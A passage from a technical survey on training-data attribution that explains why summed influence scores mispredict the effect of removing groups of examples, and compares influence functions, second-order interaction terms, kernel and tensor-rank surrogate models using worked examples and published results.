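average effect = p Σ_{i in G} θ_i − Σ_{S⊆G, |S|≥2} (−1)^|S| (p/(1−p))^(|S|/2) c_S.

The first part is what a linear datamodel predicts, with the usual factor p for deletions from a random subset. The second part contains only interactions within the group. Interactions between the group's examples and other examples can matter a lot for a particular training set, but they average to zero over random training subsets.

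For a pair, the second part is −c_S × p/(1−p), so a negative Fourier coefficient means that the two examples are redundant, and a positive one means that they are complementary. The coefficient for the two cat photographs is −p(1−p), which adds p² to the effect. At p = 0.9, the linear prediction for removing both is 0.18, while the true average effect is 0.99. For two images that the network needs together, the coefficient is +p(1−p), and the linear prediction is 2p², twice the true effect.

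### Why a small average error doesn't protect a chosen group

At p = 1/2, the factor √(p/(1−p)) is 1, so the theorem leaves the coefficient of every interaction unchanged. At p = 0.9, the factor is 3, so the theorem multiplies the coefficient of a pair by 9, that of a triple by 27 and that of a set of ten by 59,049. An interaction too small to affect the average error of a linear datamodel can then dominate the effect of removing the group.

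The reason is that random subsets almost never leave out a whole group. All members of a group of size m are absent with probability (1−p)^m. If the mean squared error over all random subsets is B_≥2, the total weight at degree 2 and above, then the mean squared error over this rare kind of subset can be as large as B_≥2/(1−p)^m. Taking the square root gives the worst-case bound that Saunshi and colleagues prove for the error in the average group effect:

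error ≤ √B_≥2 / (1−p)^(m/2).

The bound grows exponentially with the size of the group. Every two extra members double it at p = 1/2 and multiply it by ten at p = 0.9.

Some outcomes come very close to the bound. For the ten interchangeable planes at p = 1/2, the best linear function has a mean squared error of less than 0.001. Yet it predicts that deleting all ten lowers the outcome by 0.01 on average, when the true average drop is 0.999. The error in that prediction is 0.989, just under the bound of 0.995. Testing the function on additional random halves of the pool would hardly reveal the problem, because only about one in a thousand of them lacks all ten planes.

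### A majority of eleven

The planes are an extreme case because one of them is enough. Saunshi and colleagues consider a milder case, in which a network classifies a test image correctly if its training set contains enough related images. Suppose there are 11 related images, the outcome is 1 if more than half of them are in the training set, and p = 0.9.

Adding one of these images changes the outcome only if exactly five of the other ten are present, which has probability 252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or 0.0015. Deleting the image lowers the outcome by 0.9 times that on average, or about 0.0013. If these effects added up, deleting all eleven would lower the outcome by about 0.015. But the subset contains more than half of the images 99.97% of the time before the deletion and none of them afterwards, so the outcome actually falls by 0.9997, or 68 times the prediction.

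Saunshi and colleagues also state a general lemma for majorities like this one. If p > 1/2, deleting m of the related images costs at least

(1/(2(1−p)))^(m−1)

times the average cost of deleting one. At p = 0.9 this factor is 5^(m−1). The next table compares the lemma with exact values for the eleven images.

| Images deleted | Sum of single effects | True average effect | Lower bound from the lemma |
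|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.0027 | 0.0080 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0040 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.0054 | 0.149 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.0080 | 0.9997 | 4.2 |
| 11 | 0.0147 | 0.9997 | 13,000 |

The bound holds for two and three images but fails from four onwards, and for six it exceeds 1, the most that the outcome can fall. The lemma is stated for any constant fraction of the related images, but its proof approximates the binomial probabilities and assumes that the fraction is small. The effect does grow exponentially while the group is small, but it must stop growing once the outcome reaches its minimum.

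The direction of the error also depends on p. At p = 1/2, deleting one of the eleven images lowers the outcome by 0.123 on average, so the individual effects sum to 1.35. Deleting all eleven lowers it by only 0.5, because half of the random subsets already lacked a majority. The same eleven images are redundant as a group at p = 0.9 and complementary at p = 1/2.

### Group effects in trained models

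Sums have been much more accurate on real data than the majority example suggests. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tried to find cases where they fail. They trained regularised logistic regressions on five datasets covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and texts about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Some groups were random, but most contained examples that ought to act together, such as those with similar features, similar gradients or large influences on the same test example.

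They then removed each group from the full pool, retrained, and compared the actual changes with those that influence functions predicted. They measured changes in the model's raw prediction on a test example, its loss on that example, and its loss on the removed examples. The rank correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were often far too small, with large absolute and relative errors.

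The correlations also persisted for groups that arise naturally. In a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, Koh and colleagues grouped the examples by the crowdworker who wrote them. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the test loss was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text.

The sum can have a high rank correlation with the true effect and still be very inaccurate. In the majority example, both rise with the number of images deleted, so the sum never ranks a less harmful deletion above a more harmful one, even though it is wrong by a factor of up to 124. The groups that Koh and colleagues built differ in size by a factor of 100. If bigger groups usually have bigger effects, that variation in size alone would make the groups easier to rank correctly.

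The CIFAR-10 removal experiments by Ilyas and colleagues are better evidence against exponential growth. In these experiments, the sum of the coefficients tracked the actual fall in the average margin. Saunshi and colleagues interpret the published removal curves as showing that the effect grows at most in proportion to the number of images removed.

They suggest that measuring the margin instead of the probability explains much of the difference. In their sigmoid model, the log-odds have no interaction terms, so the theorem gives exactly p Σ θ_i for every group. The raw prediction of a logistic regression is also on the log-odds scale. But scale can't fully explain the results of Koh and colleagues, because the test loss is curved and its rank correlations were also high. Scale also doesn't explain why the predictions were too small.

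### Why sums of influences are usually too small

The regression on the four points A to D shows where the underestimates come from. Statisticians call a point's share of the total curvature its leverage. In a regression with one parameter, the exact change in the slope after removing a group is

(sum of the predicted changes) / (1 − sum of the leverages).

Influence functions leave out the denominator because they use the curvature of the full pool. One could also divide each point's effect by 1 minus its leverage, which corrects it exactly, and then add up the corrected effects.

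| Points removed | Sum of influence predictions | Sum of exact single effects | Exact joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.24 | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| C and D | 0.24 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| B and D | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The correction closes less than a third of the gap for C and D, which together account for 80% of the curvature, and it makes a perfect prediction worse for B and D. Knowing every leave-one-out effect exactly is therefore not enough to predict the effect of removing a pair.

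When a model has only one parameter, every example affects that parameter, but in a model with thousands of parameters, two unrelated examples mostly affect different directions and interfere with each other much less. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses this by multiplying each example's influence by 1/(1 − h_i), where h_i is the example's leverage, and adding up the results. This corrects for the curvature lost by removing each example on its own, but not for the curvature that several examples share.

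The correction matters most when the number of parameters d is close to the number of examples N. In unregularised linear regression, the leverages add up to d, so the average leverage is d/N. The typical correction is 0.1% with a million examples and a thousand parameters, but a factor of about 2 when there are only twice as many examples as parameters.

This also explains why the predictions ranked the groups well despite being far off in size, a question Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples have similar leverages, influence functions underestimate all the effects by about the same factor and preserve their order. If the leverages differ, the predicted order can also be wrong. Rubinstein and Hopkins found such a case in a logistic regression that separated 9,600 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs using 2,048 features from a pretrained network. The relation between predicted and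 actual effects depended on how they had chosen the groups, so a group with a larger predicted effect could have a smaller actual one. The rescaled sums remained accurate.

They ran the same comparison on photographs, e-mails and sound recordings, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training set each time. The rescaled sums were more accurate on every dataset, though they still had visible errors on the sound recordings. The two methods agreed when there were many more examples than features. They also agreed when the regularisation was strong, because a strong penalty adds curvature that remains when examples are removed.

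Rubinstein and Hopkins also estimate how large a group can be before interactions between its members make the rescaled sum inaccurate. For least-squares regression with random Gaussian inputs, the group must be much smaller than N/√d, ignoring constants and logarithms. With N = 10,000 examples and d = 2,500 parameters, N/√d is 200. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers groups of up to about N/d², which is less than one example here. Random inputs are a favourable case, however. Near-duplicates point in the same direction regardless of the number of parameters, and the theorem's assumptions exclude them.

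### Searching for the most influential group

The errors matter more when people use the sum to choose a group than when they use it to assess a group chosen another way. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies the search for the k examples whose removal changes an outcome the most. There are too many groups to try them all, so the usual method scores each example once and takes the k with the highest scores. The paper proves that this method can fail even in linear regression.

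It can fail for k = 1 if the scores are influences, because influences don't account for leverage. In the four-point regression, B and D have influences of the same size, but removing D changes the slope more than twice as much as removing B does.

For larger groups, the method can fail even with exact single effects. One cause is what Hu and colleagues call amplification, where a group's effect far exceeds the sum. If a linear regression contains c copies of an example with leverage h, removing all of them has

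c(1−h) / (1−ch)

times the effect of removing one. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.09 each, this is 91 times, where a sum would give 10. The ratio has no upper limit as ch approaches 1, which is when the copies are almost the only data about some direction.

Another cause is cancellation. Removing an example moves the fitted model, which can turn another example's residual from positive to negative. Removing the second example then pushes the prediction back. Removing either example alone may have a large positive effect, while removing both has a smaller effect than removing just one.

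An adaptive search removes the highest-scoring example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats this k times. Hu and colleagues prove that this finds the best pair in their cancellation example, as long as the best pair includes the best single example. Otherwise, the search first removes an example outside the best pair and so can't find that pair.

A made-up regression with one parameter shows both the benefit and the limit of the adaptive search. It contains two copies of an example, each with an influence of 0.10 and a leverage of 0.40, and two ordinary examples, each with an influence of 0.18 and a leverage of 0.05. No other example has a positive influence. Removing one copy alone raises the slope by 0.17, and removing one ordinary example alone raises it by 0.19. Scoring once therefore selects the two ordinary examples, which together raise the slope by 0.40.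 The adaptive search selects one ordinary example and then, after refitting, one copy, which together raise it by 0.51. The best choice is the two copies, which together raise it by 1.00.

Hu and colleagues compared the two searches on a linear regression predicting the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network on handwritten digits. The adaptive search found more influential groups on average in all three, at every group size they tried. Its drawback is that it requires refitting, which for the neural network meant retraining five models at each step. They used approximations to reduce the computation.

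Their results also led them to question the LDS, which tests attribution methods by adding up scores. They ask whether a high LDS reflects better attribution or just a closer fit to the doubtful assumption that effects add up. The LDS does compare the sums with real retraining, so a method can't score well if its sums fail badly on the subsets tested. But a good LDS is weak evidence about the groups involved in the worst-case bound and in the failures these searches found, because the tested subsets are random and almost never leave out such a group entirely.

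### Adding a term for pairs

For some outcomes, sums of influences fail completely. Hu and colleagues give the example of the training loss. Training has already minimised the loss, so its gradient is zero and every example gets an influence score of zero, even though removing examples changes the loss. Predicting that change requires second derivatives.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add them. Let v_i be the change in the parameters that the usual influence function predicts when we remove example i, let ∇m be the gradient of the outcome, and let K be the matrix of the outcome's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Expanding the outcome to second order gives

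predicted change = Σ_i ∇mᵀv_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j v_iᵀKv_j,

where i and j run over the group. The first sum is the ordinary prediction. The second contains a term for every pair, and also a term for each example with itself. If the outcome is a loss that curves upwards, the pair term is positive when two examples move the parameters in similar directions and negative when they move them in opposite directions.

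For example, suppose the loss is e²/2, where e is the error of one prediction and equals 0.2. If removing each of two near-duplicates raises e by 0.1, removing one raises the loss by 0.025, and removing both raises it by 0.060, more than the 0.050 obtained by adding the two separate effects. For removing both, the ordinary influence estimate is 0.040, and the second-order formula gives 0.060. The same formula works for adding examples, with the sign of the first sum reversed. If adding each of two near-duplicates lowers e by 0.1, adding one lowers the loss by 0.015, and adding both lowers it by 0.020, less than the 0.030 obtained by adding the separate effects.

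In two-class logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that the pair term is the product of the two examples' prediction errors and a measure of how similar their inputs are. Two examples with similar inputs are redundant if they have the same label, because their errors have the same sign, and complementary if their labels differ, because their errors have opposite signs. For example, a classifier can learn where the boundary between cats and dogs lies from similar photographs of a cat and a dog, but not from two similar photographs of cats.

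The method captures only one of the two sources of interaction that Koh and colleagues identified in their error analysis. It accounts for the curvature of the outcome but still adds up the parameter changes v_i, as if removing examples did not change the curvature of the training loss. If the outcome is the slope in the four-point regression, K is zero, and the prediction for removing C and D stays at 0.24 instead of 1.20. The second-order method of Basu and colleagues refines the parameter changes but does not account for the curvature of the outcome. Neither method is likely to predict the effect of removing all ten interchangeable planes if the network fits each plane so well that its gradient is almost zero, since every v_i is then almost zero too.

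Heo and colleagues tested their formula on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They built groups of similar examples, removed each group, retrained from scratch and measured the change in average test loss. On handwritten digits, ordinary influences had a high rank correlation with the actual changes, but in the harder cases they had almost none. The pair term raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. Also adding Basu and colleagues' correction either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially. Because the examples in each group were similar, the gain for random groups may be smaller.

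They also used the pair term to select training data. Their procedure adds one example at a time and penalizes candidates that would move the parameters in the same direction as those already selected. In a test with small networks on handwritten digits, selection by ordinary influences picked examples mostly from a few classes, and networks trained on them did worse than networks trained on a random selection. With the pair term, the selection was about as varied as a random one and gave a lower test loss.

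In a larger test, they made a separate selection of 13,534 examples for each of seven tasks, from about 270,000 requests with model answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on each selection. The table shows the scores on three of the tasks and the average over all seven. RDS+ selects examples for their similarity to the task.

| Selection method | GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | SQuAD (reading) | Average of seven tasks |
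|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Sum of influences | 19.4 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| RDS+ | 58.4 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| Influences with the pair term | 52.7 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

The plain sum did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks, and adding the pair term improved results on all seven. The two methods differ only in that term, so the comparison is good evidence that overlap between the selected examples was the problem. It is weaker evidence that the formula predicts group effects accurately at this scale, because the formula estimates the effect of adding examples to an already trained model's data, while Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the selected examples alone.

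## What do functions with interactions predict that linear ones miss?

Second-order influence functions estimate interactions from the derivatives of one trained model. One can also learn interactions from many retrained models, in the way that a linear datamodel learns the effects of single examples. The obvious extension gives every pair of examples its own coefficient:

g(z) = θ_0 + Σ_i θ_i z_i + Σ_{i<j} θ_ij z_i z_j.

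For the two near-identical cat photographs, this function is exact when θ_1 = θ_2 = 1 and θ_12 = −1. But the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, each with its own coefficient. Least squares without a penalty needs at least as many training runs as coefficients. At 17 seconds per run, 1.25 billion runs would take one graphics processor more than 670 years. Including triples would add 21 trillion coefficients.

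An ℓ1 penalty reduces the number of runs needed if only a few pairs matter, because the number then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate terms. Going from 50,000 candidates to 1.25 billion only doubles that logarithm. The computation is still infeasible, because the inclusion vectors of the 300,000 runs by Ilyas and colleagues take up about 60 gigabytes, and a table with a column for every pair would need 1.5 petabytes.

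Chance makes the search even harder. In 300,000 half-size runs, any two images appear together in about 75,000, and each of the other three combinations of presence and absence is about as common. This gives the estimated interaction of a pair a standard error of 0.7% of the margin's standard deviation between runs. If none of the 1.25 billion pairs interacted, the largest estimate would be about six standard errors from zero, so a real interaction smaller than about 4.5% of the standard deviation could not be distinguished from false ones. Every workable method therefore assumes some structure that rules out most interactions or relates them to one another.

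### A few large Fourier terms

One such assumption is sparsity, meaning that a small number of Fourier coefficients account for most of the outcome. SPEX, Kang and colleagues' method for explaining a language model's output, uses a sparse Fourier transform, an algorithm that searches for the large coefficients without listing all the candidates. With 100 input features, SPEX needs about 20,000 evaluations of the model to find interactions of up to five features, although there are 75 million sets of five. Each of these evaluations runs a trained model on a partly masked input. Applied to training data, each evaluation would instead require retraining the model, so 20,000 evaluations for 100 units would take a lot of compute.

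In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of evaluations by about a factor of ten by also assuming that when a set has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. For example, if {3, 7, 9} has a large coefficient, then most of {3, 7}, {3, 9} and {7, 9} do as well. For a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning task, they took the sets with the largest coefficients, removed one member from each, and found that over 80% of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest. This evidence comes from masked inputs, and training subsets might behave differently.

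The algorithm has four steps:

1. Collect the outcomes for random subsets.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to them. A tree splits the subsets by whether they contain a certain example, splits each part again by another example, and predicts a constant for each final part. Boosting adds up many trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. In the tests on masked inputs, about 200 were enough.
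4. Refit these coefficients by regression if that improves the predictions on held-out subsets.

The conversion in step 3 is exact. At p = 1/2, suppose a tree splits on example i and predicts R if i is present and L if it is absent, where R and L may depend on other examples. The tree equals (R + L)/2 + u_i (R − L)/2. For the two cat photographs, a tree can predict R = 1 if the first is present and otherwise split on the second, which gives L = 1/2 + u_2/2. Substituting gives 3/4 + u_1/4 + u_2/4 − u_1u_2/4, which is the Fourier expansion of this outcome. A tree with at most three splits on any path can only produce terms up to degree 3.

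Trees suit this kind of structure because the fitting procedure chooses one split at a time. A pair normally enters a tree only after one of its members has reduced the error alone. The procedure has no basis for choosing the first split if single examples have no average effect, as in the earlier case of an outcome that is best when cats and dogs are equally common. Butler and colleagues found that trees did poorly in simulations with large interactions that lacked the smaller ones.

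They applied the method to CIFAR-10 using the 300,000 half-size runs of Ilyas and colleagues, and analysed 60 test images, six from each class. In their experiments on masked inputs, they used between two and eight times n log₂ n evaluations for n features. For the 50,000 training images, n log₂ n is about 780,000, so the 300,000 runs were 0.38 times that number.

The strongest redundant pairs consisted of training images that closely resembled the test image and each other. The strongest cooperating groups often mixed classes, and Butler and colleagues suggest that such images together shape a boundary between classes that none of them could shape alone. For a test image of a frog, one of the "cooperating" pairs was actually two redundant pictures of birds, which they attribute to larger interactions involving the same birds. Such mistakes are possible because they rank pairs by the coefficient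 of the uncentred product z_i z_j. That coefficient is the interaction of two images when every other training image is absent, and none of the 300,000 training sets was close to that condition.

The case study is useful for finding candidates to inspect or leave out when retraining. It doesn't compare the prediction error on new subsets with that of a linear fit, so we don't know how much of the variation in margins these interactions account for. Butler and colleagues did make that comparison on masked inputs, where their method reproduced the outputs roughly 15% to 25% more faithfully than a lasso fit.

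### Similar subsets, similar outcomes

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, assume instead that the outcome varies smoothly over subsets. Their units are usually whole training tasks rather than single examples. They measure the similarity of two subsets by a kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−γ × number of units in which z and z′ differ),

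where a larger γ makes the similarity fall faster. The prediction for a new subset is a weighted sum of its similarities to the observed subsets:

g(z) = Σ_j a_j k(z^(j), z).

Each run has one weight a_j, however many interactions there are. Kernel ridge regression, a penalised least-squares fit, finds the weights for m runs by solving a system of m equations.

The Fourier expansion shows what smoothness means here. In centred variables at p = 1/2, the kernel is a constant times

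Σ_S ρ^|S| u_S(z) u_S(z′), with ρ = tanh(γ/2).

The fit therefore allows interactions of every degree but penalises higher degrees more. At γ = 0.2, ρ is about 0.1, so the penalty on a pair's coefficient is ten times that on an equally large coefficient of a single unit, and the penalty on a triple's is a hundred times as large. All pairs get the same penalty, so the kernel does not favour fits that use only a few of them.

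Using distance to decide which observed subsets to rely on when predicting the outcome for a new one works best with a modest number of units. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 differ in about 50% of the 50,000 images, give or take 0.2%, so almost all observed subsets are about equally far from a new one, and distance is of little help in choosing among them.

To avoid retraining thousands of times, Zhang and colleagues estimate the outcomes as well. Like TRAK, their method treats one trained network as linear in its parameters and compresses the gradients by random projection. But they solve a new logistic regression for every subset, which takes seconds, so the estimated outcomes can contain interactions.

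The average error of the linear approximation ranged from 0.4% to 2.4% of the network's output across four settings. That isn't necessarily small, because the approximation has to predict how the output varies between training subsets. If the output varied by only 2%, an error of 1% would be half of that variation.

The next table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes on new subsets. The kernel predicts each outcome directly, whereas the usual LDS uses a sum of scores as the prediction.

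| Setting | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on addition modulo 97 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Transformer trained on a quadratic formula modulo 97 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Language model with example film reviews in its prompt | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Language model with example coin-flip puzzles in its prompt | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on ten robot tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel did better in all five settings, though usually by a small amount. On addition, where the relative gain is largest, the kernel's result had a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs, as large as the gain. In the two language-model settings, the subsets are examples in a prompt and the model is not retrained, so only the other three rows are about training.

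Another experiment suggests that the training method can determine whether a linear function works. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on the quadratic formula and considered subsets with 90% of the data. With ordinary gradient descent, the curvature of the loss kept rising during training, and the linear function's rank correlation eventually fell to 0.01. With two methods that limit curvature, the correlation stayed fairly steady. The kernel worked with all three training methods.

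### High degree but low rank

Some simple outcomes have Fourier expansions that are neither sparse nor low-degree. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if its training set contains all of 24 groups of examples. The outcome is the single product z_1 z_2 … z_24, which has degree 24. At p = 1/2, all of its 16.8 million Fourier coefficients have the same size, so keeping only a few hundred of them, or only those for pairs of groups, would discard nearly all of the function.

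The outcomes on all subsets of N groups form a tensor, a table with N dimensions and two positions along each, for absent and present. The tensor has rank one if every entry is a product of N numbers, one for each dimension. The 24-way product has rank one because each group contributes a factor of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent.

Heidari and colleagues fit functions of low tensor rank. Their simpler model, called CP after the canonical polyadic decomposition, is a sum of R products,

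g(z) = Σ_r Π_j (a_rj + b_rj z_j),

where r runs over the products and j over the groups. The CP rank of an outcome is the smallest R that represents it exactly. This model has 2NR numbers to fit, and its interactions can have any degree up to N.

Substitutes also have low rank. For the ten interchangeable planes, the outcome is 1 − (1−z_1)(1−z_2)…(1−z_10), with degree 10 and rank 2. If a question needs one group from each of two sets of three substitutes, the outcome is

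[1 − (1−z_1)(1−z_2)(1−z_3)] × [1 − (1−z_4)(1−z_5)(1−z_6)].

This expression has degree 6 and expands into four products. For a pool of 24 groups, a CP model of rank 4 has 192 parameters to fit, while a polynomial with every term up to degree 6 has 190,051.

A linear function has a surprisingly high CP rank, which is 24 if all 24 groups have nonzero coefficients. But a sum of two products can approximate it arbitrarily closely, because (Π_j (1 + εθ_j z_j) − 1)/ε approaches Σ_j θ_j z_j as ε goes to 0.

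The other model of Heidari and colleagues, the tensor train, represents linear functions exactly at rank 2. It puts the groups in a fixed order and replaces the numbers in a single product by small matrices,

g(z) = A_1(z_1) A_2(z_2) … A_N(z_N).

Each matrix depends on whether one group is present. Multiplying the matrices from left to right carries r numbers from each group to the next, where r is the rank. For the two sets of substitutes, two numbers are enough if substitutes are next to each other in the order. If they are scattered, the calculation may have to carry information about both sets at once, which can raise the rank. Unlike the CP model, the tensor train therefore depends on a good order.

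One fits either model by gradient descent on the squared error and chooses the rank using held-out subsets. Unlike linear regression, this fit can end in a poor solution, depending on the initial parameters.

### The 24-group reasoning task

The 24-group arithmetic task has this structure, with three substitutes for each of two steps. Each question also has a third step, which is in every training set. Heidari and colleagues included each group in a training set with probability 1/2. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct final answer, averaged over a question's starting numbers.

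The next table gives the squared error on 256 new subsets, divided by the variance, so always predicting the mean would score 1. The last column gives the typical error, on the log-probability scale, in predicting the effect of removing from the full pool all three groups that teach a step.

| Fitted function | 256 subsets | 512 subsets | 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error with 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
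| Linear | 0.749 | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Pairs | 0.626 | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Pairs and triples | 0.669 | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.869 |
| Kernel | 0.562 | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| CP | 0.490 | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| Tensor train | 0.472 | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 |

(All the functions, including the linear one, also contain a correction for the number of groups in the subset. The correction alone has an error of 0.918 with 1,024 subsets.)

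Both tensor models predicted better from 512 subsets than any other model did from 1,024. With 1,024 subsets (0.006% of all possible subsets), the tensor train's error was 89% lower than the linear function's.

The polynomials probably failed more because there was too little data than because their degree was too low. In the idealised right-or-wrong version of the task, the best linear function would leave 60% of the variance unexplained, the best function with pairs 19%, and the best function with triples 3%. But a function with triples has 2,325 coefficients, and Heidari and colleagues had only about 820 subsets for fitting them, because they kept a fifth of the 1,024 for choosing the settings. The measured error with triples was 34%, hardly better than with pairs alone.

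The joint removals are harder to predict because they start from the full pool. A random subset contains about 12 of the 24 groups, so a function fitted to such subsets must extrapolate far to reach sets of 21 and 24. Adding triples slightly improved predictions on random subsets but made predictions of joint removals much worse than a linear function's. Even the tensor train was typically wrong by 1.4, or a factor of about four in the probability of the correct answer, compared with a factor of about 15 for the linear function.

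The linear function also poorly predicted the effect of removing one group from the full pool, which should be almost zero because two substitutes remain. Its typical error was 1.18, compared with 0.56 for both the tensor train and the correction for subset size alone.

A task built around low-rank interactions is the most favourable kind of test for the tensor models. Heidari and colleagues also used their knowledge of the task, basing one of the two orders they tried for the tensor train on which groups teach which step. The CP model does not depend on the order and did nearly as well, which suggests that the good results did not require this knowledge. But a third, tree-shaped tensor model did worse than the linear function, with an error of 0.766 with 1,024 subsets. Low rank is evidently not enough if the model has the wrong form or is fitted badly.

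In a smaller version with 12 groups, a question needs three optional steps, and two groups teach each step. Heidari and colleagues ranked all 220 triples of groups by their estimated interaction and checked whether the triples that cover all three steps came first. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.05 for a random one. With 160 new subsets, the tensor train scored 0.76 and the polynomial with triples scored 0.32. With 48 or 64, the polynomial scored slightly higher.

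### Results on more ordinary data

In the fine-tuning experiment on sport and music, Heidari and colleagues used 88 selections from ten groups of documents. On held-out selections, a linear function explained 57.9% of the variance, a function with pairwise terms explained 56.5%, and a single CP model explained 66.8%. Averaging CP models of several ranks raised this to 73.4%. The pairwise function may not have improved on the linear one because it has 56 coefficients, estimated from at most 88 selections.

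The gain for a single CP model is plausible but uncertain. Its results had a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points across 15 splits of the same selections into fitting and test sets. Another version, the best of eight fits with different starting points, explained only 61.6%.

AG News is a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on all 256 subsets of eight groups of these articles, training only small matrices added to the model. They then compared estimates of the groups' Banzhaf and Shapley values. With 128 subsets, the tensor train reduced the median relative error from 0.170 to 0.163 for Banzhaf values and from 0.356 to 0.329 for Shapley values. An estimator designed for Shapley values reached 0.123. Over the whole range of budgets, low-degree polynomials and kernels did better than the tensor models.

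A separate AG News experiment used ten groups and naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts. The linear function's normalised error was 0.522 with 128 subsets and 0.479 with 512, while the tensor train's was 0.041 with 128. Polynomials and kernels, which also allow interactions, came close to that with 256, so the important step for this classifier was allowing interactions at all.

No single assumption about interactions suits all the outcomes tested. On data from motion sensors, a polynomial predicted best with 128 subsets and the tensor train with 512. The largest test had 500 units, each a candidate example for a language model's prompt. In that test, the tensor train's typical error was about 10% lower than the linear function's on coin-flip puzzles and 3% lower on arithmetic problems, where a kernel's error was lower still.

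### What one number per group leaves out

People often reduce a fitted function to one score per group. This is easy with a CP model, because replacing the z_j with inclusion probabilities turns g into its multilinear extension, and we can calculate the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score from its derivatives. For a linear datamodel, all three scores equal the group's coefficient, because the group's effect doesn't depend on which other groups are present.

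The accuracy of these scores still depends on the fit. In one test, Heidari and colleagues trained a classifier on ten groups of data, three of which had wrong labels. The typical error in the Shapley values was 0.068 for the linear function, 0.055 for the tensor train and 0.010 for a kernel.

Even perfect scores lose information when they are added up or used to rank groups. In the idealised 24-group task, the six groups that matter to a question have the same Shapley value by symmetry, so adding up a subset's scores only counts how many of the six it contains. Three substitutes for one step then get the same total as two groups for one step and one for the other, though only the second combination is enough to answer the question. At p = 1/2, the correlation between this sum and the outcome is 0.63, even if the function used to compute the scores is fitted perfectly.

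In the 12-group task, Heidari and colleagues ranked sets of four groups by the outcome each fitted function predicted for the whole set. The top set covered all three steps in every case for the tensor train, the kernel and the polynomial with triples, but in only 65% of cases for the linear function. When they instead chose the three groups with the highest Shapley values from each function, the chosen groups covered all the steps in 40% of cases for the tensor train and 20% for the kernel and the polynomial.

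The two tests differ slightly, since a set of four has one more place than it needs. Still, 40% is about what perfect Shapley values should give, because the six useful groups would have nearly equal scores and 8 of the 20 ways to choose three of them cover all the steps. The best result, 60% for a tensor train added to a linear function, is 12 successes out of 20, which could be luck.

Zhang and colleagues also reduced their kernel to one score per unit by averaging its predictions over random subsets that contain the unit. When units are drawn independently, this average is the overall mean plus (1−p)θ_i, so it ranks units by their average influence, as a linear datamodel does. Choosing prompt examples by these scores still gave a loss of 0.02 on the coin-flip puzzles, compared with 0.05 when choosing by linear coefficients. Since the averaging removes the interactions, the kernel's advantage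 must come from better estimates of average influence or from chance.

### When the extra retrainings are worth it

Every kind of function can be fitted to the same retrainings, so one can start with a linear fit and see whether more runs reduce its error. In the 24-group task, going from 512 to 1,024 subsets barely reduced the linear function's error but more than halved the tensor train's. If the linear error levels off well above the retraining noise, interactions are the likely reason, and the next few hundred runs are better used to fit a function that includes them.

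Noise can make those runs not worth doing. If 80% of the variance of a CIFAR-10 margin between subsets is linear, and the noise variance is 3.4 times the total variance between subsets, interactions account for less than 5% of the variation in single runs. In the 24-group task, by contrast, all the networks in a comparison started from the same initial weights, which removes one major source of noise.

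A fitted function is useful when there are too many subsets to retrain on each one, such as the 10,626 ways to keep four of 24 groups. One can then retrain on the most promising few to check them. Heidari and colleagues tested only 20 joint removals, and anyone who wanted to know just those effects could have retrained 20 times instead of fitting a function to 1,024 runs and accepting its errors.

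So far, functions with interactions have clearly predicted better than linear ones only in pools of about ten to 24 groups, where each group is present in half of the runs and has a large effect. Nobody has yet shown a similar gain for single examples in a pool of 50,000. Dividing such a pool into a few dozen groups makes interactions between groups measurable, but it hides interactions within each group, including those between near-duplicates placed in the same group.
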